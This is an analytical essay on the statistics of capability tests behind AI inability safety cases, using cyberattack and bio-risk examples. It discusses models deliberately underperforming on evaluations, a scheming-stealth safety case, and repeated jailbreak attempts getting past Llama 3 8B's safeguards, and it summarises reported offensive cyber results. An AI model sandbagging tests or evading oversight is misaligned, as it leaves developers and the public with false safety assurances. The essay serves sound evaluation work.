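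Statisticians call this kind of reweighting poststratification, and the commenter who described the psychologists' habit recommends it for generalizing from experiments. It makes researchers ask what they must assume to apply a result from one setting to another, not just whether the result generalizes. It can't correct for kinds of tasks that the test leaves out.

### Measuring the distance to the dangerous tasks

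Proxy tasks differ from threat-relevant ones by design, so even with a good random sample of proxy tasks, generalizing to threat-relevant tasks requires a subject-matter argument. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much the two kinds of tasks differ. The paper studies how much an AI model increases a person's ability to cause harm, but the method could also apply to a model working alone.

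Experts would rate each task on 18 features, such as its complexity, the chemistry knowledge it requires, the tools involved and how easily somebody could detect the activity. A formula turns the ratings of two tasks into a similarity score. Researchers would then measure performance on many pairs of tasks to learn how similar a proxy task must be to its target before performance on the proxy predicts performance on the target.

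In Vaccaro and colleagues' worked example, the proxy is a protocol for making a harmless protein from mail-order materials, and the target is a plan for acquiring biological materials that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The similarity score is 0.78, which they convert into an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. They chose the numbers for illustration, not as estimates. With the same numbers, a proxy with a similarity score of zero would still have a 68% chance of being valid. The two tasks have similar ratings on knowledge and reasoning but very different ratings on features of the risk, such as how far the harm could spread.

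The standard for validity also needs work. In the main text, a proxy should explain more than a quarter of the variance in performance on similar tasks, but in the appendix the threshold is a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%. Even a proxy that meets the main text's standard can leave most of the variance unexplained. An inability argument requires that a model that fails the proxy tasks is very unlikely to be able to do the dangerous ones, and a positive correlation between the two scores is not enough to show that.

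The full procedure is also hard to carry out because it requires results on the target tasks, which are dangerous to test. Vaccaro and colleagues would first check that proxies predict performance on other safe tasks, and only then extend the conclusion to dangerous ones. This makes the subject-matter span shorter and better documented, but the last step still depends on expert judgement. For whole sets of tasks, they suggest averaging the similarity over all pairs of proxies and targets. A reviewer would do better to check how similar each target is to its closest proxy, because the average can be high even when a dangerous task resembles none of the proxies.

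### More tasks or more scaffolds

The scaffold is another part of the test that evaluators seldom choose at random. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* shows how little extra tasks can help when a test uses only a few scaffolds. Its main data are 29,923 runs of 54 models on nine agent benchmarks, each with only two or three scaffolds. The question is how reliably a benchmark would rank the models themselves, regardless of scaffold. Reliability here means the share of the variance in measured performance, compared across models, that comes from lasting differences between them:

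reliability = M / (M + T/K + S/L + R/(KL)),

where K is the number of tasks and L the number of scaffolds. M is the variance between models. T measures how much models differ in which tasks suit them, S does the same for scaffolds, and R is the remaining variation. As K grows, the terms with T and R disappear but S/L stays the same.

On these benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise it by at most 0.097. For Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test with 300 tasks, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Reliability was 0.935 or more when the same benchmarks were used to rank fixed combinations of model and scaffold, because the scaffold's effect then counts as part of what the test measures.

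These figures describe rankings and don't directly apply to upper bounds. If every model failed every task, a benchmark couldn't rank them, but the failures could still support a useful bound on each one. The analysis also assumes that new tasks resemble those already in the benchmark, and the paper notes that this doesn't show that a benchmark represents all real-world uses.

A related finding that matters more for inability arguments is that scaffolds can change which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score. A model that fails a task with one scaffold may therefore succeed with another. The analysis gave an 84% probability that task-specific differences are larger between scaffolds than between models.

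An evaluator making a population claim can vary the scaffold without running more attempts. The 7.2% bound needs only one attempt per task, so the 25 attempts at each task could consist of five with each of five scaffolds. The chance that all 25 fail is at most the chance that a single attempt with the best scaffold for that task fails. If every attempt at every task fails, 7.2% therefore bounds the average success rate of somebody who picks the best of the five scaffolds for each task. The claim doesn't cover scaffolds that the evaluator didn't try.

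### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer should first ask for a written definition of the population that states how important each kind of task is. The definition should be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new task belongs. The reviewer can test this by giving two experts the same 20 candidate tasks and checking whether they accept the same ones. Jo and Wilson offer an "Evaluation Card" on which researchers document and justify the assumptions behind an evaluation, and the definition would fit well there.

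The reviewer also needs a record of how the team selected the tasks. It should list every task the team considered, including the ones it dropped, with the date of each decision and the reasons for it. It should also show whether anybody tried the tasks on a model first and, if so, which model. In the example with 60 tasks, the 20 successes would appear only in this record. Without a record, the reviewer can ask the team how uneven the selection might have been and use the table of selection chances to see what bound would remain. If the team can't defend even a rough answer, it may need an argument that doesn't rely on random sampling.

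Tasks by other authors provide a more direct test. These authors should work from the written definition, without seeing the original tasks or the model's results. Suppose they write ten tasks and the model solves two of them, after failing all 40 of the original ones. If the two sets were equally hard, the chance that both solved tasks would be among the new ten is

(10 × 9)/(50 × 49) = 3.7%,

so the reviewer should suspect that the original tasks were unrepresentative. Ten further failures would be much weaker evidence that the original selection was fair. On their own, they are compatible with an average success rate of up to 26% on the new authors' tasks.

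Finally, the reviewer should ask for results by task family, including the number of tasks and attempts in each, even if every result is a failure. Readers who disagree with the team about which attacks matter most can then apply their own weights. They can also see where coverage is thin. For example, they could not tell from a total of 1,000 failures that only two tasks tested network intrusion.

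## Working out which claim an inability argument needs

The tested tasks have to be a fair sample only if the inability argument uses them to draw conclusions about other tasks, and some arguments don't. If every successful attack requires one particular task, the evaluator can test that task and ignore all others. To find out which claim an argument needs, a reviewer has to trace it from the harm to the score and mark each step that relies on statistics.

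### From the risk to the score

Clymer and colleagues start from an unacceptable outcome. A red team (a group that plays the attacker) lists strategies that would lead to it and designs proxy tasks for each strategy. In one of their examples, the outcome is that a model steals the weights, or learned parameters, of a more powerful AI system. The strategy is to break into the laboratory's servers over the network, and the proxy task is to find weaknesses in a login system, given a list of relevant information. The developer then has to argue that the model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, that fine-tuning brings out whatever ability the model has, that the model won't gain the ability later, and that the red team is nearly as good as real attackers at finding strategies.

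The cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues has more levels. Its top claim, that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, splits into one claim about conventional attacks and one about novel attacks. For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models that each name a type of attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer must show that the model would not raise this person to the next tier, "cybersecurity apprentice". Two sets of capture-the-flag exercises serve as proxy tasks, and the developer uses experiments with people, or expert estimates, to determine which score counts as apprentice level. The lowest claim is that the model scored no higher than this threshold.

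The lowest claim needs no statistics. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined this template in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* and noted that the claim follows directly from the test record. The next claim up is about what the model can do, which the developer has to infer from a limited number of attempts. In the running example, the developer uses the 1,000 failures at this step to derive a bound for the 40 tasks. Goemans and colleagues write that a score might understate a model's ability because of weak elicitation (too little effort to bring the ability out) or deliberate underperformance. They don't mention bad luck, although a model that solves a task 30% of the time has a 70% chance of failing a single attempt.

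Elicitation is a separate problem that more attempts can't solve. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes its capability tests as a "lower bound for potential capabilities", because better prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out more. An inability argument needs an upper bound. The bounds of 0.30% and 7.2% are upper bounds only for the evaluator's setup, so the developer has to argue separately that no attacker's setup would do much better. If the model worked alone in the test, this argument also has to cover setups in which a person steers it.

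A model whose average score is below a human baseline may also still be better than the humans at some tasks. Suppose that apprentices solve 20% of the 40 exercises on average, while a model always solves the same two and never solves the others. The model scores only 5%, but it may be better than the apprentices at those two. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that combined scores can miss real capabilities.

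The remaining inference is from the proxy tasks to the threat-relevant tasks. Whether it is statistical depends on why the developer considers the proxies adequate. Goemans and colleagues allow two reasons: the proxies may resemble necessary steps in the attack, or they may otherwise strongly predict success at tasks the attack requires. The template presents these reasons as alternatives, but they call for different evidence. If a task is a necessary step, a model that can't do it can't carry out the attack, so the evaluator needs a bound for that task only. The result from a task that is merely a predictor has to support a conclusion about tasks that nobody ran.

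Goemans and colleagues also advise developers to evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models, since a model that can't enable a basic attack probably can't enable a sophisticated one. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) lists what every inability argument based on capability tests has to assume. The developer must have identified every capability that could lead to harm, and either the tests must cover all of these capabilities or failure on the existing tests must be highly predictive of failure on the missing ones. The first option is an argument from a complete list, while the second treats the tests as a representative sample unless the developer can explain why failure should carry over.

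An argument can therefore rest on a necessary step, an easier task, a complete list or a representative sample. One example can illustrate all four. A developer wants to argue that a small model can't help a technical non-expert break into a power company's network. The 40 proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, and the model has failed all 1,000 attempts.

The example needs a small model because the strongest ones can already complete many such exercises. Goemans and colleagues suggested taking tasks from Cybench, a public collection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that Anthropic's Mythos has completed every task in it. According to The Decoder, a later version of Mythos also solved a simulation of an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. Developers of such models can still argue inability at a higher threshold. For example, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 does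 not reach the company's highest level of cyber risk, and reported that the model could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish against hardened targets.

### A step that every attack needs

Suppose an attacker can reach the power company's control systems only by taking over one gateway computer, and one of the 40 exercises faithfully reproduces that step. An attack that makes one attempt at the gateway can't succeed more often than that attempt does. So an upper bound on the model's probability of success in this exercise is also an upper bound on the success probability of any such attack in which the model has to take over the gateway.

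The evaluator has 25 failures at the gateway exercise, which give a bound of 11.3%. The other 975 attempts were at different tasks, so they don't tighten this bound. If the evaluator had made all 1,000 attempts at the gateway, the bound would be 0.30%. With only one task, there are no differences between tasks, so ρ is zero, the design effect is 1 and every attempt counts in full. For a population claim, the evaluator should instead spread the attempts over as many tasks as possible.

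The bound improves if the attack needs several of the tested steps. Suppose it needs two, with 25 failures at each, and succeeding at one doesn't affect the chance of succeeding at the other. The attack's success probability is then the product of the two. The product is largest when the steps are equally likely to succeed, and 50 failures then put each one at no more than

1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%.

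The bound for the whole attack is the square of this, or 0.34%.

It is hard to show that the step is necessary and that the attacker needs the model to do it. An attacker who can take over the gateway without help, or buy access from somebody who already has, doesn't need the model. Specifying the attacker in the risk model, as Goemans and colleagues do, partly solves this problem, since a technical non-expert presumably couldn't do the step alone, but they might still buy access.

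*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding candidate steps. The team at Google analysed more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks, and selected seven typical attack patterns. They then looked for the bottlenecks in each pattern, the stages that take the most time, effort or knowledge, by using records of real breaches and asking experts to estimate how demanding each stage is relative to the others. A bottleneck is a good place to look for a necessary step, but attackers may still be able to avoid it. If writing a new exploit takes months, an attacker may send a deceptive email instead.

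OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) uses the necessary-step argument to conclude that the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex does not reach the "High" threshold for cybersecurity, the level at which a model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. OpenAI analysed past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each one required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to increase the damage or avoid discovery. If all three skills are necessary, a model that lacks any of them is below the threshold. OpenAI tested each skill with one benchmark.

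The evidence that the skills are necessary comes from a sample of incidents. If an analyst examined 30 independent incidents and all of them required a certain skill, up to 9.5% of incidents of that kind might not require it, by the same calculation that gives 7.2% for 40 tasks. OpenAI doesn't say how many incidents it examined. Most past attackers were also people, who may have needed skills that an attacker with thousands of copies of a model can replace with persistence.

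The gateway exercise copies the task that the attacker has to do, whereas a benchmark contains only some of the many tasks that use a skill. OpenAI notes that its test of consistency, CVE-Bench, covers only web applications. A model could fail all of it and still be able to exploit operating systems. The argument therefore needs a population claim to show that the model lacks a necessary skill, and the design effect applies in full to that claim.

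This kind of argument typically fails when somebody finds a way round the step. In its scheming argument, Google DeepMind assumed that a model would need stealth at the level of top humans to cause severe harm, partly on the grounds that people under ordinary oversight can't cause such harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives two counterexamples. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. These cases show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls and cause enormous damage without any stealth, although both were accidents and so don't show that a scheming model could arrange something similar on purpose.

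At the power company, the way around the gateway might be a maintenance contractor's password that gives direct access to the control systems. The bound for the gateway would still be correct, but it would no longer limit the attack.

### A task that is easier than the attack

A developer who can't identify a necessary step may still be able to argue that every threat-relevant task is at least as hard for the model as one of the tested tasks. No threat-relevant task would then have a higher success probability p than the largest p among the tested tasks. Because every attempt failed, the bound of 11.3% holds for all 40 exercises at once, so it also holds for every threat-relevant task that is at least as hard as one of them.

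This is again a claim about fixed tasks, so repeated attempts lower the bound. With 100 failures at each exercise, it would fall from 11.3% to 3.0%. The population design effect doesn't apply, because the argument treats the success rate on each exercise as an upper limit for particular dangerous tasks, and differences between the exercises don't make those limits less certain.

The upper bound on the average success rate over the threat-relevant tasks depends on how the tasks are matched to the exercises. If each exercise is the ceiling for an equal share of the tasks, the average is at most 0.30%. If one exercise is the ceiling for half of the tasks, the average could be as high as 5.6%, because the success probability p on that exercise alone could be 11.3%. A developer who quotes 0.30% should therefore also publish the matching.

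Clymer and colleagues recommend testing models on easier versions of dangerous tasks to demonstrate a margin of safety. If a model can't do a much easier version, modest improvements in prompting or scaffolds are unlikely to make it dangerous. But a stronger model may solve the easier version, and the developer then learns little about whether it could carry out the full attack.

The most convincing way to make an easier task is to start with the full attack and remove obstacles. The evaluator might copy the power company's network, switch off the monitoring, supply a working password and tell the model which file contains the weakness. A model that could carry out the full attack should be able to complete this easier version, unless the changes confuse it or make it suspect a test. OpenAI acknowledges that its Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks, doesn't yet represent a hardened target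 with defences and monitoring. A failure there is therefore more informative than a failure against a hardened target would be, though a success is less alarming.

Relying on somebody's judgement of difficulty is much riskier. NIST compared the question writers' difficulty labels on GPQA-Diamond (hard undergraduate, hard graduate or expert level) with the difficulty it estimated from the results of 22 language models. The median difficulty for the models was nearly the same in all three groups, and difficulty varied most among the hard undergraduate questions. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. The labels also cover a narrow range, since every question in GPQA-Diamond is supposed to be difficult. Labels that distinguish trivial tasks from expert ones would probably match difficulty for models more closely.

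Rodriguez and colleagues' cyber results suggest that they do better on average but can still mislead. Gemini 2.0 Flash attempted 50 challenges that had not been published:

| Difficulty label | Challenges | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strawman | 2 | 2 |
| Easy | 8 | 4 |
| Medium | 28 | 4 |
| Hard | 12 | 1 |

The share of challenges the model solved falls with each step up in difficulty, but the model failed four easy challenges and solved a hard one. An evaluator who had tested only those four and relied on the difficulty labels would have concluded that the model could not solve the hard one.

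More fundamentally, difficulty isn't a single scale. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, developed a score called SOLVE for how hard it is to find weaknesses in software and write exploits for them. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* explains that a full cyber operation requires more than these skills, so the new version adds four capabilities: gathering intelligence, keeping the operation hidden, deceiving people, and planning and coordinating the whole operation.

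With five scales, one task is clearly easier than another only if it is no harder on any of them. A typical capture-the-flag exercise requires a lot of exploit writing and no deception, while tricking a power company's engineer into revealing a password requires a lot of deception and no exploit writing. Neither task is clearly easier than the other, so 1,000 failures at the exercises don't give an upper bound on the model's chance of tricking the engineer. The developer can use the easier-task argument for attacks that depend on exploits, but needs other exercises, or another argument, for attacks that depend on deception.

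### A complete list of the ways in

The developer could also try to list every way into the network. Suppose experts name 60, and the evaluator builds a suitable exercise for each, draws 40 of them at random and observes 1,000 failures. The finite-list formula applies, so the design effect is smaller than for an endless population, but the failures are still compatible with the model always solving two of the 20 untested exercises.

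If the model can solve just two of the 60 exercises, or 3.3% of the list, it has two ways in, which is enough to defeat an inability argument. To rule out with 95% confidence that there is even one exercise the model always solves, the evaluator would have to test more than 95% of the list, or at least 58 exercises. Testing all 60 would be simpler. If the model then failed all 25 attempts at each exercise, the evaluator could make a fixed-task claim, with an upper bound on the success rate of 11.3% for each exercise and 0.20% for their average. Listing the tasks therefore helps most when the list is short enough to test completely.

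The argument fails if the list is incomplete. Balesni and colleagues note that there is no agreed procedure for ensuring that a threat model is complete, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that this kind of uncertainty may be the core challenge for safety cases. Some attack methods are secret for national security reasons, and others are known but seldom tested. Rodriguez and colleagues found that AI cyber tests concentrate on exploiting weaknesses and often overlook reconnaissance, avoiding detection and keeping access to a system after breaking in, although models show significant potential in these areas.

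Two teams that work separately can roughly estimate how many ways into a network they have both missed. Suppose one team lists 40 ways, the other lists 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40 ways, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the ways that exist, there are 30/0.6 = 50 in total. The teams have found 46 between them, so about four are missing. This estimate is probably too low, because an attack that is hard for one team to think of is usually hard for the other too.

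No team can list attacks that nobody has invented, so Goemans and colleagues split all attacks into conventional and novel ones, which makes the division complete by definition. For novel attacks, their template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticizes this part of the template for attaching evidence to the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, without an argument that connects the two.

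In Barrett and colleagues' version, such an argument would have to establish that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day, and that the developer takes the model offline within a day of the top-level safety claim becoming false. They point out that attackers work to avoid detection and sometimes exploit weaknesses for long periods before anybody notices. The second claim is also a prediction about people, because executives would have to withdraw a profitable product within a day. A test of the model can't support either claim, however many tasks it contains.

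### A sample of possible attacks

If none of these arguments is available, the developer has to treat the 40 exercises as a sample of the ways the model might help an attacker. This is a claim about a population of tasks, so the design effect applies in full and the number of tasks matters far more than the number of attempts. The bound is 7.2% if the exercises were independent random draws. This inference usually fails because the selection of exercises was biased.

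GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate varied widely with the choice of tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved 19 of 197 challenges in one collection (10%), 7 of 11 long attack scenarios in another (64%), and all 22 medium and hard challenges in a third, counting a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once. An ordinary confidence interval from any one collection would have been a poor guide to the success rates on the other two. The model also found and exploited previously unknown weaknesses in several real systems, so even its lowest score was not evidence of general inability.

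A developer who says that the exercises are "strong predictors" may mean that models that fail them have always failed at realistic attacks too, rather than that the exercises are a random sample. Goemans and colleagues suggest supporting such a claim with expert estimates, experiments, or tests of how well people can forecast results under new conditions. Evidence of this kind is about models, so the relevant sample size is the number of models.

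Suppose the developer finds 20 earlier models that failed all the exercises, and all 20 also failed a realistic but safe attack simulation. If the 20 models were independent draws from a population that included the new model, up to 14% of models that fail the exercises could still succeed in the simulation. Running each of the 20 models a thousand times wouldn't lower this figure. In practice the evidence is weaker, because many models are successive versions from the same few developers, and a new model may be the first trained in a different way. The design effect applies here too, because attempts are grouped within models, just as they are grouped within tasks in the rest of the example.

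Exercise scores also have to predict simulation results for low-scoring models. Across all models, the two scores may correlate closely because strong models do well on both and weak models do badly on both. That correlation is weak evidence about whether a model that scores zero on the exercises could occasionally succeed in the simulation. The developer should report the simulation results of the models that failed the exercises as well as the overall correlation.

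### Does every safety case need a population claim?

A critic could object that there is no real distinction between these arguments. A safety case is always about future harm, so it has to cover attacks that haven't happened yet. Deming would have called any study that supports such a conclusion analytic. On this view, the developer is always generalizing from tested tasks to untested ones, so the correct bound is always 7.2% or worse.

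The critic is right that the conclusion always reaches beyond the tested tasks, but a sample isn't the only way to support it. Clymer and colleagues illustrate inability with a robber who is an infant and can't walk. We can conclude that the infant won't steal a diamond without testing it in a random sample of museums, because a thief has to be able to move around. That requirement holds in every museum, including those that haven't been built yet. Similarly, if every attack on the power company has to go through the gateway, that includes next year's attacks.

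Arguments from a necessary step or an easier task therefore still need support, but more of it has to come from knowledge of the attack and less from statistics. In Cornfield and Tukey's terms, the statistical span of the bridge becomes short and strong, and the subject-matter span has to cover the remaining distance. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming argument found this second span much weaker. They judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in actual use.

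*Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that people consider an aircraft safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. Nobody designs a language model's inabilities in this way, so an AI developer usually has less knowledge to build the subject-matter span from.

Moving the burden still has an advantage, because a developer who relies on a necessary step or an easier task has to state a precise premise that experts can try to refute. For example, a critic can refute the premise that every attack needs the gateway with a single counterexample, such as the contractor's password. By contrast, the premise that 40 exercises resemble a random sample of all attacks is vague and usually known to be false. If experts try hard to refute a precise premise and fail, that is evidence for it.

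Doubt about the premise limits how confident the developer can be in the conclusion, however many attempts it runs, and so does doubt about whether the test was working. If experts think there is a 10% chance of a way round the gateway, the developer can't be more than 90% confident.

This limit becomes stricter as an argument gets longer. Barrett and colleagues calculated how confidence combines in one small part of the cyberattack template, which has seven components that all have to hold. For 95% confidence in the whole part, the developer needs 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. A 95% bound from a test, used as one of the seven, would take up the entire 5% of permitted doubt. (A confidence level isn't strictly the probability that a claim is true, so combining the two is only a rough guide.) Raising the confidence level to 99.3% loosens the bounds in the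 power company example:

| Argument and evidence | What the failures bound | At 95% | At 99.3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Necessary step, 25 attempts at it | Success probability of the step | 11.3% | 18.0% |
| Necessary step, 1,000 attempts at it | Success probability of the step | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Easier tasks, 25 attempts at each of 40 | Success probability of any task they cover | 11.3% | 18.0% |
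| Complete list of 60, with 40 tested | Exercises that the model could always solve | 2 | 4 |
| Representative sample of 40 | Average success rate in the population | 7.2% | 11.7% |

The bounds in the table are for different quantities, so the argument with the smallest bound isn't necessarily the best. A bound of 11.3% on a necessary step limits every attack that requires that step. If the bound is 7.2% on a population average, the model could still succeed every time at 7.2% of the tasks, which would be a serious problem if an attacker could choose which tasks to use.

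Most safety cases will combine several kinds of argument, as OpenAI's did, so a reviewer has to examine each step separately. The reviewer can ask the developer to complete this sentence: "If the model could cause this harm, it would have succeeded at [tested task], because [reason]." If the reason is that the harm can't happen without the task, or that the task is the same attack with obstacles removed, a fixed-task bound is enough for that step. If the reason is only that the tested tasks are similar to the dangerous ones, the step needs a population claim.

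## Allowing for an attacker who chooses tasks and retries

A low average success rate limits harm only if attackers behave like the evaluator, who doesn't look for easy tasks. A real attacker can retry after a failure, move to another target, or start with the tasks that the model does well. How much this helps the attacker depends on how success probabilities vary between tasks, which the average doesn't show.

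### Two populations with the same average

Suppose the model has an average success rate of 1% in two very large populations of tasks. In population A, it has a 1% chance of solving each task. In population B, it always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the rest.

| What the attacker does | Chance of success in A | Chance of success in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One try at one random task | 1% | 1% |
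| 100 tries at one random task | 63% | 1% |
| One try at each of 100 random tasks | 63% | 63% |
| One try at the task the model does best | 1% | 100% |

The 63% is 1 − 0.99^100. In A, each try has a new 1% chance of success, whether or not the attacker changes target. In B, the model will always fail a task it has failed once, so only a new target gives a new chance.

Differences between tasks can therefore lower the risk or raise it. An attacker who wants to break into one particular power company would do better in A. B is far more dangerous if the attacker would accept any power company as a target and can tell which ones the model can break into.

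If an attacker solves a task with probability p on each independent try, the chance of solving it at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is concave in p, so for a given average p, differences between tasks reduce how much retrying helps on a randomly chosen task. Nine tries solve 99.8% of tasks if every task has p = 1/2, but only 90% if p is spread evenly from 0 to 1.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this slowdown in data on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. On any single problem, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. The average success rate over problems improves much more slowly, because a few problems with a tiny p stay unsolved even after many tries. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Repeated attacks got past its safeguards on every request within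 the permitted number of tries, and the average success rate of attacks on it rose faster than for the other models.

The 1,000 failures in the running example nearly rule out population A, where retrying helps an attacker, but are only weak evidence against population B, where choosing tasks does. The chance of 1,000 failures is about 1 in 23,000 in A and 67% in B. The 67% is the chance that 40 random tasks include none the model can solve.

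### Mean, share and maximum

A safety case might bound the mean success probability, the share of tasks that the model can solve, or the highest success probability in the population. In B these three quantities are 1%, 1% and 100%. In A the mean and the maximum are both 1%, and the share is either 0% or 100%, depending on whether a 1% chance counts as being able to solve a task.

The mean is the right quantity for an attacker who tries each of k random targets once, because the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − μ)^k. The 7.2% bound doesn't limit this attacker much. If μ were 7.2%, an attacker with 40 targets would succeed somewhere with probability 95%, since the evaluator calculated the bound as the rate at which 40 failures in a row have a 5% chance. To hold the attacker's chance to 5%, the evaluator would need failures on more random tasks than the attacker has targets, by a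 factor of

ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.

For 40 targets, that is more than 2,300 tasks. The same factor applies to repeated tries at a single necessary step. If an attacker could make 100 tries at the gateway computer, the evaluator would need about 5,840 failures there.

For an attacker who keeps retrying one random task, the share of tasks the model can solve matters more than its mean success rate. The 25 attempts per task did not tighten the bound on the mean, but they do tighten the bound for this attacker. Because the model solved none of the 40 tasks, the chance of at least one success in 25 tries at a random task is at most 7.2%. If the test had made only one attempt at each task, the bound for 25 tries would have been 85%. If the attacker can make 100 tries, the bound from the actual test rises to 26%.

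If an attacker knows which tasks the model does best, the evaluator has to bound the model's highest success probability p on any task in the population, and random sampling can't do that. Suppose the model always solves one task in a million and never solves the others. A random sample of 40 tasks would miss every solvable task 99.996% of the time, and even a random sample of a million would miss them all 37% of the time. The evaluator can put a ceiling of 11.3% on p for all 40 tested tasks, but the ceiling for the population stays at 100%. To lower it, the developer needs an argument about the structure of the attack, such as a step that every attack requires, or an assumption about how p is distributed among the rare tasks that the model does best.

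A sample of tasks can easily miss serious successes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes running the model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source software. The model took complete control of the program's execution on ten separate, fully patched targets. Ten ways to take over widely used software would be valuable to an attacker, but the mean success rate was only about 0.14%. An evaluator who had run the model once on each of 40 random entry points would have had a 94% chance of seeing no such success.

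### When the model does the choosing

An attacker doesn't need to know which tasks a model does well if the model can identify them itself. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 50 categories of crash in the JavaScript engine of the Firefox 147 browser and asked it to turn one into a working exploit. Anthropic ran five trials starting from each category, 250 in all, but the model could survey all the crashes and pick another. Almost every successful trial used the same two bugs, whichever category it had started from.

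*Firefox 147*, an unofficial summary of the results, gives a full-success rate of 72.4%. When Anthropic removed the crashes from those two bugs, the rate fell to 4.4%. If the evaluator had made the model stay with its assigned category in each trial, the average would probably have been much closer to 4.4%, and would have badly understated what the model could do for someone who needed only one exploit.

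A model can also choose the wrong bugs to work on. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, made at least partial progress in 4.4% of trials when all the bugs were present and in 12.0% when the best two were removed. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suggested that the model recognized those two bugs as promising but couldn't exploit them, and that it explored the other bugs more deeply when those two were absent.

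### Extrapolating to rarer tasks

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast the tail from the highest success probabilities in a small test, in order to predict harmful answers that a model might give after release but not during testing. Each query corresponds to a task, and the chance that the model's answer is harmful corresponds to p. They forecast the highest p among n queries, the share of queries with p above a threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each of n queries once.

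Their method gives each query a score of −log(−log p), which rises with p. They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly with that score. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

In practice, every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p for the best query by the same factor. If the best query in 100 has p = 10^−6 and the best in 1,000 has p = 10^−4, the factor is 6/4, or 1.5. The best in 10,000 should then have p = 10^−2.7 (0.2%), and the best in 100,000 should have p = 10^−1.8 (1.7%). Evaluators could therefore use a test of 1,000 queries that produced no failures to anticipate failures at 100,000.

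Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler forecast, which assumed normally distributed scores, was too low 72% of the time. The better method's average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of its misses must have been very large.

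In most of these experiments, p was the probability of one specific harmful text, which anyone with access to the model's output probabilities can compute without sampling. The probability of success at a long cyberattack exercise can't be computed this way. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues estimated p by sampling 100 to 500 answers per query, and correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 50% three times out of four.

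The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that attackers don't adapt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify two further conditions. The straight line has to continue well beyond the test data, and the test has to include the kinds of query that will produce the highest scores. They used the method on real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tried.

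A better forecasting formula may not help. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, nobody can predict the rare scores from the common ones. Population B is an extreme case, because 40 tasks with p = 0 give no sign of the one in a hundred that the model always solves. Their solution is to fine-tune the model until its tail fits the forecast, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. However, an outside evaluator usually can't modify the model.

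The 1,000 failures don't provide enough information for either kind of extrapolation. The estimated p is zero for all 40 tasks, so every score is minus infinity and there is no line to fit. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) instead fits a beta-binomial model to predict how many tasks a model will solve with many more tries. Its predictions came closer to the results from 10,000 samples per problem than those of earlier methods did. But with no successes, the best-fitting curve puts every p at zero, so the predicted number of solved tasks stays at zero however many tries are made. The method also assumes independent tries with a fixed p, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each failure.

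Importance sampling makes rare events easier to observe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers alter the model so that harmful answers become more common, then reweight the results to estimate the original model's rate. With 500 samples, this can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 for a given query. A similar method might tighten the bound for a tested task if an altered model could solve it, but it would provide no information about untested tasks.

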